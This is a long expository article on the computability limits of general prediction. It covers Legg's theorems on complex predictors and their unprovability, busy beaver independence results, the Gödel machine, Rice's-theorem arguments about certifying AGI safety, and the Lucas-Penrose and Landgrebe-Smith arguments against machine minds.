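Collecting the predictors is difficult because some programs answer for short strings but run forever on longer ones. The program again uses a built-in count, this time of how many programs shorter than *n* bits are true predictors. At step *k*, it tests all the candidates on every string of up to *k* symbols, and stops when the number that have answered every time matches the count. These may at first include a few programs that are not true predictors, but each of those eventually fails a test.

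Every predictor in the collection makes infinitely many errors on the resulting sequence. To see why, suppose there are three predictors and one of them makes only five errors in total. The lowest error count then never exceeds five. At each step, the predictor with the lowest count makes another error. Each predictor can do this at most six times, because its count is then above five and no longer the lowest. The sequence could therefore have at most 18 steps, but it is infinite.

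A predictor for this sequence therefore needs about *n* bits of information that it could never get from observing the sequence.

### One short program for all the fast sequences

These sequences are hard to learn because they take so long to compute. Legg proves that one fixed program learns every sequence for which some program, from some point on, writes the *n*th symbol within 2ⁿ steps. Here *n* is the symbol's position in the sequence, not a limit on complexity.

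1. After seeing *n* symbols, run every program of up to *n* bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each.
2. Keep the programs that have written at least *n* + 1 symbols and whose first *n* symbols match the data.
3. Guess the next symbol written by the first of these programs, in a fixed order with shorter programs first. If none are left, guess 1.

Suppose a program *q* generates the sequence within the time limit. Once *n* is at least the length of *q* and the limit has taken effect, *q* is always among the programs kept. Only finitely many programs come before it in the order. Any of these that generates a different sequence eventually disagrees with the data, and any that generates the same sequence gives the right symbol whenever the predictor uses it. The predictor therefore makes only finitely many errors. It needs no built-in count, so its length is the same for every sequence it learns, however complex.

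The predictor is also too slow to be practical. There are just under 2ⁿ⁺¹ programs of up to *n* bits, and each runs for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps, so one guess takes about 2²ⁿ⁺² steps. For *n* = 50 this is 2¹⁰², or about 5 × 10³⁰ steps. A computer running 10¹⁸ steps per second would need about 160,000 years to predict the fifty-first symbol, and each further symbol would take four times as long as the last. If the shortest program for a sequence has 1,000 bits, the predictor does not run that program until it has received 1,000 symbols, when each guess takes more than 10⁶⁰² steps.

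Legg notes that a limit that grows much faster than 2ⁿ steps, such as 2 to the power 2ⁿ, would also work. This fits a general theorem that Barzdin and Freivalds proved in the 1970s. In the version given in *Learning Recursive Functions* (Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007), a predictor that always answers can learn every sequence in a set exactly when one computable time limit covers the whole set, meaning that each sequence has a program that stays within the limit on all but finitely many symbols.

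Together with Legg's lower bound, this shows that a very general predictor uses its extra length to specify a time limit. A limit that covers every sequence of complexity up to *n* must take about *n* bits to describe. If it had a much shorter description, we could replace 2ⁿ in the fixed predictor with that limit and get a predictor shorter than the bound allows. The count *h* is one way to specify such a limit, because it determines how long the predictor waits.

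### Whether the bound survives when time counts

Legg claims that his lower bound extends to any reasonable complexity measure that accounts for computation time, since reversing a guess takes almost no extra computation. The same applies to memory. A short program can learn all the fast sequences, which may seem to contradict the extended bound.

The two results are consistent because the fixed predictor is not simple under a measure that counts time. The predictor is short, but it takes about 2²ⁿ⁺² steps per guess. Applying Putnam's construction to it produces a sequence that also has a short program, but that program has to run the predictor for every symbol. The sequence is therefore not one of the fast ones, so the predictor's failure on it does not contradict the lemma.

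Any predictor that learns all the fast sequences must be slow, however long its program is. Suppose such a predictor never took more than 1.5ⁿ steps to make a guess after *n* symbols. A program that wrote the opposite of each guess would then produce its first *n* symbols in about 2 × 1.5ⁿ steps, plus some overhead. For large *n* this is less than 2ⁿ, so the program would generate a fast sequence that the predictor never learned.

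Legg's extension is therefore correct if "complex" means that a predictor needs either a long description or a lot of computation to run. But the fixed predictor proves that a predictor for the fast sequences doesn't need a long description. Since the elegance of a theory depends only on its length, the extension adds nothing to the case against elegant theories.

Legg recognises that limiting only the sequences makes the problem trivial. If their computation time is limited, the fixed predictor succeeds. If the memory of the machine that generates them is limited, the search for repeating blocks succeeds. A machine with ten bits of memory, for example, has at most 1,024 internal states, so it must soon return to an earlier one and start repeating itself. Legg suggests limiting both the sequences and the predictors, and also considering how quickly a predictor learns, but warns that the analysis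 would be much harder.

Given a computable list of sequences, a predictor that follows the first one matching the symbols seen so far may make a million errors before it reaches the millionth. An earlier paper, *Inductive Inference of Recursive Functions* by Freivalds, Barzdins and Podnieks, describes a better method, which gives each sequence a weight and guesses the symbol with the greater total weight behind it. Each error eliminates at least half of the remaining weight, so the number of errors on the *n*th sequence is about log₂ *n* plus smaller terms, or a little over twenty for the millionth. The paper also shows that this is close to the best possible, because for some lists every predictor makes more than log₂ *n* − 3 errors on at least one of the first *n* sequences.

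But Podnieks (1977), in *Computational complexity of prediction strategies*, proved that predictors with so few errors can need 2 to the power 2ᶜᵐ steps for their *m*th guess, where *c* is a constant. If *c* were 1, the tenth guess would take about 10³⁰⁸ steps. A predictor that needs very little data may therefore need an impossible amount of time, even to predict a computable list.

### Legg's conclusion about theories and agents

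A constructive theory of prediction amounts to a program, so the lower bound on predictors is also a lower bound on constructive theories. Legg concludes that "elegant and highly general constructive theories of prediction simply do not exist", even with unlimited computing resources. He expects that very complex theories will also be hard to analyse, so that the development of very general predictors will at some point have to rely mainly on experiment. (His second theorem, about what nobody can prove, makes a stronger claim.)

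Legg extends the conclusion to reinforcement learners, agents that learn from rewards, because they also have to predict. If an agent rewarded for correct guesses eventually earns every reward for every sequence of complexity up to *n*, adding a fixed amount of code turns it into a predictor in Pₙ. The agent must therefore also be at least about *n* bits long.

This result applies to agents that must succeed in every environment up to some complexity. It does not limit an agent's Legg–Hutter score, which can be high even if the agent fails in some environments. Legg wrote in his thesis that he knew of no theorem limiting a computable agent's score, and computable agents can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score.

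In *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models*, Legg, Poland and Zeugmann (2008) conclude more broadly that no computable, implementable learning algorithm can be powerful enough to learn all computable data. This already follows from Putnam's theorem. Legg's theorem concerns a weaker requirement, which can be met. For every *n*, a suitable predictor exists that is only slightly longer than *n* bits.

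### How much the theorem excludes

The theorem sets a worst-case standard, so a predictor that fails on just one sequence in Cₙ is not in Pₙ, even if it learns all the others. The proof constructs one simple sequence on which a short predictor fails, but gives no reason to think that such failures are common or that they affect sequences anyone cares about.

There is some reason to think that they don't. Legg describes every sequence that the fixed predictor cannot learn as practically impossible to compute, meaning that every program that generates it takes more than 2ⁿ steps for infinitely many *n*. If a natural process produces data at a steady rate and a computer could simulate it within that limit, the fixed predictor will learn the data. If the simulation is slower, a version with a higher limit will learn it. Only a process whose simulation exceeded every computable time limit would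 defeat all of these predictors.

The slow symbols may be rare, however, and may come very late. Any opening string can be extended into a hard sequence, so any data we have ever collected could be the start of one. The same data could also be the start of an easy sequence, since endless 0s might follow. No finite amount of data can therefore show that a source is hard in Legg's sense, and a predictor that works well for the next trillion symbols might still fail to learn the sequence.

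The lengths are also small. A predictor for every sequence of complexity up to 1,000 must have about 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, the size of 125 characters of plain text. Any real learning program is far longer. A neural network with a billion 16-bit parameters takes up two gigabytes, 16 million times as much. Its file size is only an upper limit on its complexity, and a long program isn't necessarily general, but the theorem gives no reason to think that practical learners are too short.

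For a trained network, the relevant length includes whatever the network learned before it saw the sequence. A theory of learning would more naturally correspond to the training program, which is much shorter than the network it produces. But a training program of 10,000 characters can be up to 80,000 bits long, so the theorem would not rule out its learning to predict every sequence of complexity up to roughly that length.

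Legg does not say at what value of *n* a theory stops being elegant, and the theorem does not determine one. Suppose we call a theory elegant if it fits on a page of 3,000 characters, or 24,000 bits. The theorem then rules out an elegant constructive theory only when *n* is greater than about 24,000, where the theory would have to cover more than all the programs that fit on a page. One could reasonably call a one-page theory of all one-page patterns very elegant. Each extra bit also roughly doubles the number of programs a theory can cover, so the theory is still vastly shorter than a list of the sequences it predicts.

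In Legg's own construction, however, nearly all of the page would be the digits of *h*, which have almost no pattern and which nobody knows how to find. Most people would not call such a theory elegant, whatever its length. By contrast, for sequences that can be computed within a fixed computable time limit, the theory never has to get longer as *n* grows, because the same short program learns them all.

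## Legg's second theorem: the most general predictors cannot be proved to work

Nobody knows the number *h* that Legg's general predictor needs, but someone might guess it or find a different program that is just as general. We would want a proof that the program works. Legg's second theorem is that no such proof exists once the sequences to be learned go beyond a certain complexity. He modelled the argument on Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

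### Chaitin's theorem

Almost all long strings are complex, but it is hard to prove that any particular one is. Chaitin's theorem says that for every consistent formal system F that includes some basic arithmetic, there is a number L such that F cannot prove "the complexity of *x* is more than L" for any string *x*, even though the statement is true of all but finitely many strings.

The proof uses a program that, given a number *n*, lists F's proofs until it finds one showing that some string *x* has complexity above *n*. The program then prints *x* and stops. It consists of a description of F, the search code and the number *n*.

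Suppose the description and the code take 5,000 bits. Specifying *n* = 6,000 adds only about 20 bits. If the search succeeded, a program of about 5,020 bits would print a string that F proves no program of 6,000 bits or fewer can print. F could also prove, by checking each step of the shorter program, that it prints the string. F would then prove both a statement and its negation, so if F is consistent, the search never succeeds.

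F can still prove upper limits on complexity, because a program that prints *x* is all the evidence an upper limit needs.

### The same search applied to predictors

Legg replaces complex strings with general predictors. As before, Pₙ is the set of predictors that learn every sequence of complexity up to *n*. For a fixed *n*, a search program does the following:

1. List the proofs of F one by one.
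2. Stop at the first proof of a statement of the form "*p* is in Pₙ", where *p* is the full text of some program.
3. Output *p*.

The search program needs a fixed number of bits for F and the code, plus a small multiple of log₂ *n* bits for the number *n*. If it ever outputs a program *p*, then *p* has a description of that length, so K(p) is at most a constant plus O(log *n*). But by Legg's first theorem, every predictor in Pₙ has complexity greater than *n* minus a constant. For large *n* these two limits are incompatible. There is therefore a number *m* such that for every *n* above *m*, F proves no true statement of the form "*p* is in Pₙ". (Legg's 2006 paper prints the inequality for the search program the wrong way round, and his thesis corrects it.)

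For each *n*, infinitely many statements of this form are true, since changing a predictor's guess on a single string leaves it in Pₙ, but F proves none of them. If F proved one, "the first program that F proves to be in Pₙ" would be a short description of a predictor in Pₙ, and no program with such a short description is general enough to be in Pₙ.

### Whether consistency is enough

Legg states the theorem for any consistent system that can express the statements. His proof needs a stronger condition, because it assumes that the program the search outputs is in Pₙ. If F's first proof for *n* is of the false statement that some simple program is in Pₙ, the search outputs that program and no contradiction follows.

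A consistent system can prove false statements. If standard set theory is consistent, for example, it remains consistent when we add the false axiom "set theory is inconsistent", because set theory cannot prove its own consistency. This does not affect Chaitin's theorem, because a false claim that *x* is complex can be refuted by running a short program that prints *x*. No such computation can refute a false claim that *p* learns a sequence, because *p*'s latest error might be its last.

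Read literally, the theorem is even false for some systems. One such system has every statement of the form "*p* is in Pₙ" as an axiom and no way to derive anything else. It is consistent because it never proves a negation, and it proves all the true statements that the theorem says are unprovable.

We can close the gap by requiring that F can check finite computations and carry out Putnam's construction. Peano arithmetic, the usual set of axioms for whole numbers, is enough. Let D be a program that runs Legg's search until the search outputs some *p*, then writes the opposite of each of *p*'s guesses. For large *n*, D is shorter than *n* bits. Now suppose F proves a statement of the form "*p* is in Pₙ", and consider the first one the search finds.

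- F can prove that the search outputs *p*, because that is a finite computation.
- F has proved that *p* is a predictor, which means that it always answers. F can therefore prove that D writes an endless sequence and that *p* is wrong about every symbol of it.
- F can prove that D has fewer than *n* bits, so it can prove that *p* is not in Pₙ.

F then proves a statement and its negation, so it is inconsistent. Consistency is therefore a sufficient assumption for any system with this much arithmetic. The argument also proves slightly more than Legg claimed, namely that for large *n* such a system certifies no program, whether or not the program works.

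### How large is m?

Legg writes that for reasonable choices of formal system and universal machine, *m* would be "in the order of 1000", but he gives no derivation. The proof shows only that *m* is at most roughly the length of the program that searches for proofs and reverses the guesses. The estimate therefore depends on how short a program that lists all the proofs of, say, standard set theory (ZF) can be.

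People have since built small Turing machines that do almost this. Such a machine lists every proof in ZF and halts if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever, but ZF cannot prove this without proving its own consistency. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*, argues that the number of states is a fair measure of such a machine's complexity. A universal machine can be tiny because most of the complexity is in its input, but a machine that starts on a blank tape must have all of its complexity in its states.

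BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists the records. A machine with *s* states and two symbols has 2*s* entries in its table. Each entry gives a symbol to write, a direction and a next state, so the table takes about 2s × (2 + log₂(s + 1)) bits.

| Date | States in smallest known machine that ZF cannot settle | Approximate bits |
|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | 7,910 | 237,000 |
| July 2023 | 745 | 17,200 |
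| August 2025 | 432 | 9,300 |
| 13 October 2026 | 254 | 5,100 |
| 21 October 2026 | 215 | 4,200 |

Adam Yedidia and Aaronson built the 7,910-state machine, which uses a statement about graphs instead of a list of proofs. It relies on a result by the logician Harvey Friedman that has no published proof. The last two machines in the table have computer-checked proofs. People found or formalised them with help from ChatGPT and Claude.

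The table format wastes about 1,350 bits because the numbering of the states is arbitrary. Without this waste, the 215-state machine would take roughly 2,850 bits. Legg's search program also has to do more than look for 0 = 1. It must recognise a statement, written in the language of set theory, that defines a universal machine and the length of a program, and then run the program it finds. Nobody seems to have written out the search program, so the extra length is a guess.

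Legg's figure is therefore plausible but unproven, and the explicit machines suggest an upper limit of several thousand bits, which is still low enough for the theorem to matter. Even if the extra work tripled the length of the 215-state machine to about 12,600 bits, ZF could not prove that any predictor works for all the patterns whose programs fit on a page of 3,000 characters (24,000 bits).

The true threshold might be much lower than the length of the search program. Mathematicians have settled the behaviour of every five-state machine, so the smallest machine whose behaviour ZF cannot settle has between 6 and 215 states. According to BusyBeaverWiki, Aaronson conjectures that this machine has at most 20 states, which by the same formula is about 256 bits. But deciding whether a machine halts is a different problem from certifying a predictor, so this would not directly give a value for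 *m*.

### Unprovable does not mean unfindable

Legg concludes that "mathematical analysis cannot be used to discover these algorithms". This is correct if discovering an algorithm means deriving it and proving from fixed axioms that it belongs to Pₙ. Mathematics can still help a great deal in finding such an algorithm.

We can prove in set theory that Pₙ has members for every *n*, because Legg's construction works for every *n*. We can also give a finite list of programs that must include a member. For *n* = 10,000, the list contains a version of Legg's predictor for each possible value of *h*, which makes just under 2¹⁰⁰⁰¹ programs. The version with the right value is in P₁₀₀₀₀, but we can't prove which version that is.

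Someone could also find a member of Pₙ by experiment, as people have found learning programs that nobody fully understands. Tests would not settle whether the program belonged to Pₙ, because the definition allows any finite number of errors, but they could still show that it predicts useful data well.

We may be able to prove that a predictor learns a narrower class of sequences even when we cannot prove that it is in Pₙ. Suppose *p* is in Pₙ for some *n* above *m*. We can build a new predictor that checks whether the data so far consist of a repeated block of up to a million symbols. If they do, it continues the shortest such block, and otherwise it makes the same guess as *p*. The new predictor is also in Pₙ, because on any other sequence the data eventually stop fitting such a block and it copies *p* from then on. F cannot prove that the new predictor is in Pₙ, but can easily prove that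 it learns every sequence that repeats a block of up to a million symbols. There is also a complete proof that Legg's fixed predictor learns the fast sequences, which are a much wider class.

The remaining option is to add an axiom. If we add the true statement that exactly *h* programs of up to *n* bits write endless sequences, the enlarged system can prove that Legg's predictor works. But we would need a reason to believe the axiom, and it would take about *n* bits to state. A short axiom can't help much, because adding an axiom raises the upper limit on *m* by little more than the axiom's length.

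A 493-state machine from February 2026 gives an idea of how much information stronger axioms add. It extends the 432-state machine for ZF by adding the axiom of choice and a statement equivalent to the existence of arbitrarily large "subtle cardinals", infinite sets far larger than any that ZF can prove to exist. The resulting theory is much stronger, but the machine needs only 61 more states, or about 1,500 bits. Proving that a predictor works for all sequences of complexity up to a million would require axioms with roughly a million bits of information, more than any principle that mathematicians could state in a few lines.

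Legg applies the same conclusion to agents that learn from rewards. Like his first theorem, it covers only agents that must succeed in every environment up to some complexity. An engineer may well be able to prove something less ambitious about an agent.

### A learning problem that set theory cannot settle

*Learnability can be undecidable*, a 2019 paper by Shai Ben-David and four colleagues, also connects learning with unprovable statements. In the paper's problem, a learner sees a fixed number of samples from an unknown probability distribution over finitely many points between 0 and 1. It must then name a finite set that contains more than two thirds of the probability, and it must succeed at least two thirds of the time, whatever the distribution.

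The problem is easy if the points are whole numbers. We can take three samples and name every number from 0 to the largest sample. This fails only if all three samples land in a lower part of the distribution that has at most two thirds of the probability, so the chance of failure is at most (2/3)³ = 8/27, which is less than one third.

The rule works because only finitely many whole numbers lie below any given one. The points between 0 and 1 cannot be ordered this way, because there are uncountably many of them. Ben-David and his colleagues proved that a learner exists exactly when the set of these points has size ℵₖ for some whole number *k*. Here ℵ₀ is the size of the set of whole numbers, ℵ₁ is the next larger infinite size, and so on.

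The continuum hypothesis says that the interval has size ℵ₁. If it is true, there is a rule that assigns a finite set to every pair of points so that, among any three points, the set for some pair contains the third. The learner uses such a rule to name points it has never seen. But ZF with the axiom of choice (ZFC) neither proves nor refutes the hypothesis. ZFC is also consistent with the interval being larger than every ℵₖ, in which case no learner exists, so ZFC cannot settle whether the problem is learnable.

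The mathematician K. P. Hart points out in *Machine Learning and the Continuum Hypothesis* that the proof of this result does not use Gödel's incompleteness theorems, although the result is commonly described as an application of them, including in the 2019 paper. He also found mistakes in the proof of the main theorem, but says a better write-up can repair them.

In a 2019 lecture with the same title, Hart gives a stronger reason to doubt its relevance to machines. He shows that no Borel measurable function can solve the problem. This class of functions is very broad, and Hart concludes that "there is no algorithm that works". The undecidable question is therefore about the existence of a learner that no program could implement. In Legg's theorem, by contrast, the learners are ordinary programs, and set theory can prove that they exist but not which programs they are.

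### A machine that waits for proof

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a self-improving program. It starts with any program for its task and with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, its environment and the reward it should maximise. While it works on the task, it searches for a proof that replacing its code with some new code would bring a higher expected reward than continuing as it is, and it makes the replacement when it finds one.

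If the machine keeps its current program, it also keeps searching for other replacements. The proof must therefore show that switching now is better than waiting for another replacement, and Schmidhuber calls each change optimal in this sense. The starting program could even be AIXItl, the computable version of AIXI that tries every program up to a certain length.

The machine has to ignore every improvement, however large, whose value it cannot prove. For example, Legg's theorem implies that if the machine's axioms are consistent and include enough arithmetic, it can never justify a change by proving that the new code learns every sequence up to some complexity above *m*.

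This is less restrictive than it may seem, because the machine only needs to prove that a change is an improvement. A proof that the new code gives the same answers in half the time could be enough, and such proofs are often possible for programs whose overall abilities nobody understands. Finding them in reasonable time is a more practical difficulty. The proofs are also only as reliable as the axioms about the environment, which someone must supply in Schmidhuber's design. No one has built a full Gödel machine.

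### Rice's theorem and claims about unverifiable alignment

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that no algorithm can certify that an AGI is safe or will remain safe as it changes its own code. Like Majumdar's claim about certifying AGI, the argument rests mainly on Rice's theorem (1953). The theorem shows that if some programs have a behavioural property and others don't, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property.

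The proof turns a checker for the property into a solution to the halting problem. Suppose a program that never answers lacks the property, and some program *g* has it. For any program *q*, we can write a program that first runs *q* and, if *q* finishes, does whatever *g* does. The new program has the property if *q* halts, and otherwise never answers and so lacks it. We could therefore use a checker for the property to determine whether *q* halts. If programs that never answer have the property instead, we choose a *g* that lacks it and the same argument works.

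Gumbau Mezquita treats a property such as safety as a set of acceptable behaviours, so Rice's theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program. The paper models each self-modification as a computable rule that turns one program's number into the next program's. Whether safety survives the change is also a property of behaviour, and the paper uses Rice's theorem again to conclude that no algorithm can decide it in general. By this argument, appointing a second AGI as supervisor does not help, because the supervisor would need checking too.

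Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a program could in principle check every state of one fixed finite system, such as a real computer, though this may take far too long. Gumbau Mezquita argues, however, that a self-modifying system needs a guarantee for every finite system it might become. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no program can list all the logical statements that hold in every finite structure.

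As with Majumdar's claim, a particular system might be certifiable even though no checker works for every system, and designers can choose a system that is easy to reason about. Under Legg's theorem, by contrast, F cannot certify even one member of Pₙ once *n* is above *m*. The paper also uses Gödel's theorem, but that theorem gives no reason to think that the safety of a particular AGI is among the truths that a given formal system cannot prove.

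Rice's theorem does not support the paper's further conclusion that only a system whose behaviour has stopped evolving, and which is therefore "narrow", can have lasting certified safety. If safety means never sending a certain command, a fixed outer program can delete that command from everything an inner program outputs, while the inner program rewrites itself without limit. A short proof shows that the whole system never sends the command, whatever the inner program becomes.

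Gumbau Mezquita regards such shields as a sacrifice of generality, because the system cannot be free to rewrite them. This does restrict the system, but a system that can compute anything and is only unable to send one command is still quite general. That command is easy to block because a program can recognise it. A shield against deceiving people or causing harm is much harder to write, because nobody knows how to define deception or harm exactly enough for a program to recognise every case.

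## Arguments that minds exceed any computable model

If human thinking is computable, Putnam's and Legg's theorems limit people as well as machines, so they cannot show that a machine must do worse than a person. An argument that AGI is impossible therefore needs a further claim about people.

The philosopher J. R. Lucas, and later the physicist Roger Penrose, argued that for any given machine, people can recognise mathematical truths that the machine cannot prove. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that human intelligence is too complex for anyone to model well enough to build a machine that matches it. Their argument does not require human thinking to be uncomputable.

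### Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem

Gödel proved his theorem by constructing, for a formal system F, a sentence G that amounts to "F does not prove this sentence". If F proved G, it could also prove that this proof exists, and so that G is false. A consistent F therefore does not prove G, which means that G is true.

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, builds the following argument on this construction:

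1. A machine has finitely many built-in assumptions and types of operation, so the arithmetical statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system F.
2. If F is consistent and includes simple arithmetic, the machine cannot produce G as true.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true.
4. The person is therefore not that machine. The same reasoning works for any other machine, so no machine is a complete model of the mind.

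Adding G to the machine's axioms does not help, because the improved machine has a new Gödel sentence. So does a machine that keeps adding such sentences by a fixed rule. Turing had remarked in 1950 that a person who outdoes one machine has not outdone all machines at once. Lucas replies that he is asking only whether minds are the same as machines, not whether they are superior, and that one difference shows they are not the same.

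Even if the argument works, it does not rule out AGI. Lucas accepts that we may be able to build a machine to imitate any particular piece of mental behaviour, and that machines may do better than people in nearly all respects. He also allows that a sufficiently complex construction might answer Gödel's question correctly and have a mind of its own. He would no longer call it a machine in his sense, but it could still be an AGI, because that term describes what a system can do.

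### Whether people can see that the sentence is true

Most critics attack the third premise. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true. Peano arithmetic and stronger systems can prove this conditional about themselves, so a machine can prove it too. But a consistent F cannot prove its own consistency, so a person has an advantage over the machine only if the person knows that F is consistent.

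Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, uses an example to show that it can be very hard to know whether a formal system is consistent. Let F be Peano arithmetic with one extra axiom, the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem connected with the distribution of prime numbers. The hypothesis is true exactly when a certain program will never find a counterexample. If it is false, the program eventually finds a counterexample that can be verified in Peano arithmetic, so F is inconsistent. If it is true, all of F's axioms are true, so F is consistent. Nobody can therefore know whether F is consistent without solving the problem.

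Lucas could reply that an ideal mathematician with unlimited time would solve it, but this reply assumes what he set out to prove, that minds can do more than programs. We can build the same kind of F for any program by adding the axiom that the program never halts. An ideal mathematician who could judge the consistency of every F could therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

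Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines. In ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent F proves its own Gödel sentence, and Lucas's test does not distinguish the person from F. Lucas answers that our contradictions are mistakes, which we correct when we notice them, whereas an inconsistent machine would assert any statement at all. But a machine doesn't have to output everything that follows from its claims. A program could print only a stored list of a thousand arithmetical claims, two of which contradict each other.

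Lucas also holds that we must assume our own consistency to think at all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* points out that we might have to make this assumption and still be wrong.

The logician Hartley Rogers suggested a machine that adopts unproved statements and drops them if they lead to a contradiction. Lucas thought Gödel's method would work on it as on any other machine that follows rules. But Gödel's theorem is about systems whose theorems a program can list, and the statements this machine keeps forever are in general only limit-computable, so there may be no program that lists them. Such a machine can even settle on "yes" or "no" for every statement of arithmetic, with no contradictions among its final answers, though some of those answers must be false.

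A version of Lucas's argument that uses the sentence "this machine never settles on accepting this sentence" still works if everything the machine settles on accepting is true. But to claim an advantage over the machine, Lucas would need to know that this condition holds, which is much more than knowing that the machine is consistent.

Whiteley (1962), in *Minds, Machines and Godel*, replied to Lucas that he did not think "a kind of logical conjuring-trick" could settle the question. He pointed out that the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula" causes the same trouble for a person. Lucas contradicts himself if he asserts it. Everyone else can see that it is true and say so, but nobody concludes that they have a kind of mind Lucas lacks.

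### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion in a lecture in 1951. Let K be the set of all statements that an ideal human mathematician could ever prove, and assume that they are all true. Gödel concluded that at least one of the following holds:

- No program lists exactly the statements in K.
- Some mathematical questions are absolutely undecidable, meaning that even the ideal mathematician can never settle them.

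Suppose that a program lists K. The statements in K are all true, so they form a consistent system, and by the incompleteness theorem there is a true statement not in K. The negation of that statement is false, so it is not in K either. The ideal mathematician can therefore prove neither.

Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine and that no question is absolutely undecidable, but he did not claim to have proved either belief. He accepted that some program might produce exactly what people can prove, but said that people could then never know with mathematical certainty that everything it produced was correct.

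Paul Benacerraf made a similar point against Lucas in 1967. Someone who wants to write down a system's Gödel sentence has to understand the system well, and the system that describes a human mind might be too complicated for any human to understand. Lucas replied that other mathematicians and computers could help him. Even if they helped him write the sentence down, he would still need a reason to believe the system was consistent.

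William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson showed that this possibility remains open even under assumptions that favour Lucas. They worked with a formal system, described by Koellner, that combines arithmetic with rules for truth and for what an ideal mind can prove. The ideal mind knows every truth of pure logic, including ones with more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. Reinhardt proved that this mind cannot know, of any particular program, that the program produces exactly the mathematics the mind can prove. But the rules allow that some program does, and Carlson proved that they even allow the mind to know that such a program exists. Similarly, we can know that some lottery ticket will win without knowing which one. So no argument that uses only these rules can prove that the mind is not a program.

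Penrose revived Lucas's argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and concluded that mathematicians do not find truths by using an algorithm they could know to be sound. Koellner accepts this conclusion, but it leaves open the possibility that mathematicians use a sound algorithm that they cannot know to be sound.

In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose tried to avoid the problem by starting from the supposition that I am F. Since I trust my own mathematical reasoning, I can then conclude that F is sound, and that it remains sound if we add the statement "I am F". I can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of this enlarged system is true, although the system cannot prove it. But if I am F, the enlarged system should also be able to reach this conclusion, because I used only my own reasoning and the statement "I am F". Penrose takes this as a contradiction and concludes that I am not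 F.

This argument needs notions of truth and provability that apply to statements about truth and provability themselves. Such notions easily lead to paradoxes such as "this statement is false". In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (2018), Koellner constructs a formal system that handles these notions. The system can prove Gödel's disjunction, but it can neither prove nor refute either half of it, and Penrose's argument is invalid in the system.

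Stewart Shapiro objected in 1998 that nobody had stated the claim that the mind is a machine in a form both plausible and precise enough for Gödel's theorem to refute. Kashtan (2020), in *Diagonal Anti-Mechanist Arguments*, remarks that this is little comfort to people who believe the mind is a machine, since they want their view to survive the argument because it is true, rather than because it is too vague to refute.

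### Landgrebe and Smith's argument from complexity

Landgrebe and Smith published *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* in 2022 and a second edition in 2025. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out the book's argument in steps, which come to this:

1. AI applies mathematics to model the functions of the human brain.
2. The human brain is a complex system.
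3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human "neurocognitive system" in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. It is mathematically impossible to model a complex system in this way.
5. AGI is therefore impossible.

A complex system, in Landgrebe and Smith's sense, evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings, behaves differently in different contexts, and has no fixed set of possible states. They contrast it with what they call a logic system, whose behaviour explicit equations can capture. They compare building an AGI to building a perpetual motion machine.

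Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, rely mainly on the claim that complex systems are non-ergodic. A process is *ergodic* if the average over one long run equals the average over all possible runs. They illustrate non-ergodicity with a gamble described by Ole Peters. In each round, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. Average wealth over all possible runs grows by 5 per cent a round, to about 130 times the original stake after 100 rounds. But a win followed by a loss multiplies wealth by 0.9, so a player with 50 wins and 50 losses ends up with about half a per cent of the stake.

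A machine learning system's error on sample data is a good guide to its future error only if future data come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and its environment are not ergodic, so no sample is adequate and good performance in training guarantees nothing about later performance.

The conclusion doesn't follow from non-ergodicity alone. Suppose someone secretly picks one of two coins, one of which lands heads 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, and tosses it forever. This process is not ergodic, because the share of heads in a single run is 90 or 10 per cent, while the average over both coins is 50. Yet a learner can be nearly certain which coin it is after a few dozen tosses. In Peters's gamble, a learner that records the multipliers instead of the player's wealth sees a series of fair coin tosses and can work out the odds of every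 later outcome. Landgrebe and Smith warn that the gamble is much simpler than a real complex system, but then the difficulty of modelling such a system must come from something other than the property they define.

A changing distribution is a more serious problem, and real environments change. But a method without a guarantee may still work, and some guarantees don't require a fixed distribution. One is the loss bound for mixtures of predictors, though it is of little use if every predictor in the mixture is bad. Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that every predictor anyone could obtain is bad at what people do well.

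### Whether a general machine needs an exact model of a person

Rapaport rejects the third premise. He distinguishes *simulating* an ability (producing the same results by any method) from *emulating* it (producing them in the same way, perhaps down to the internal steps). Many AI researchers want only simulation. There is also no generic human brain to copy, and people's abilities vary, so an AGI only has to perform somewhere within the human range.

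He makes a similar objection to the book's claim that "inexact predictions are insufficient" for a machine that takes over complex human tasks. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof. Human drivers lack that reliability, and a car could be as safe as they are without it. People also act on partial knowledge of a complex world, and Rapaport argues that a model has to leave things out to be usable. A balloonist needs to know the temperature and pressure of the air, and would only be distracted by the positions of its atoms.

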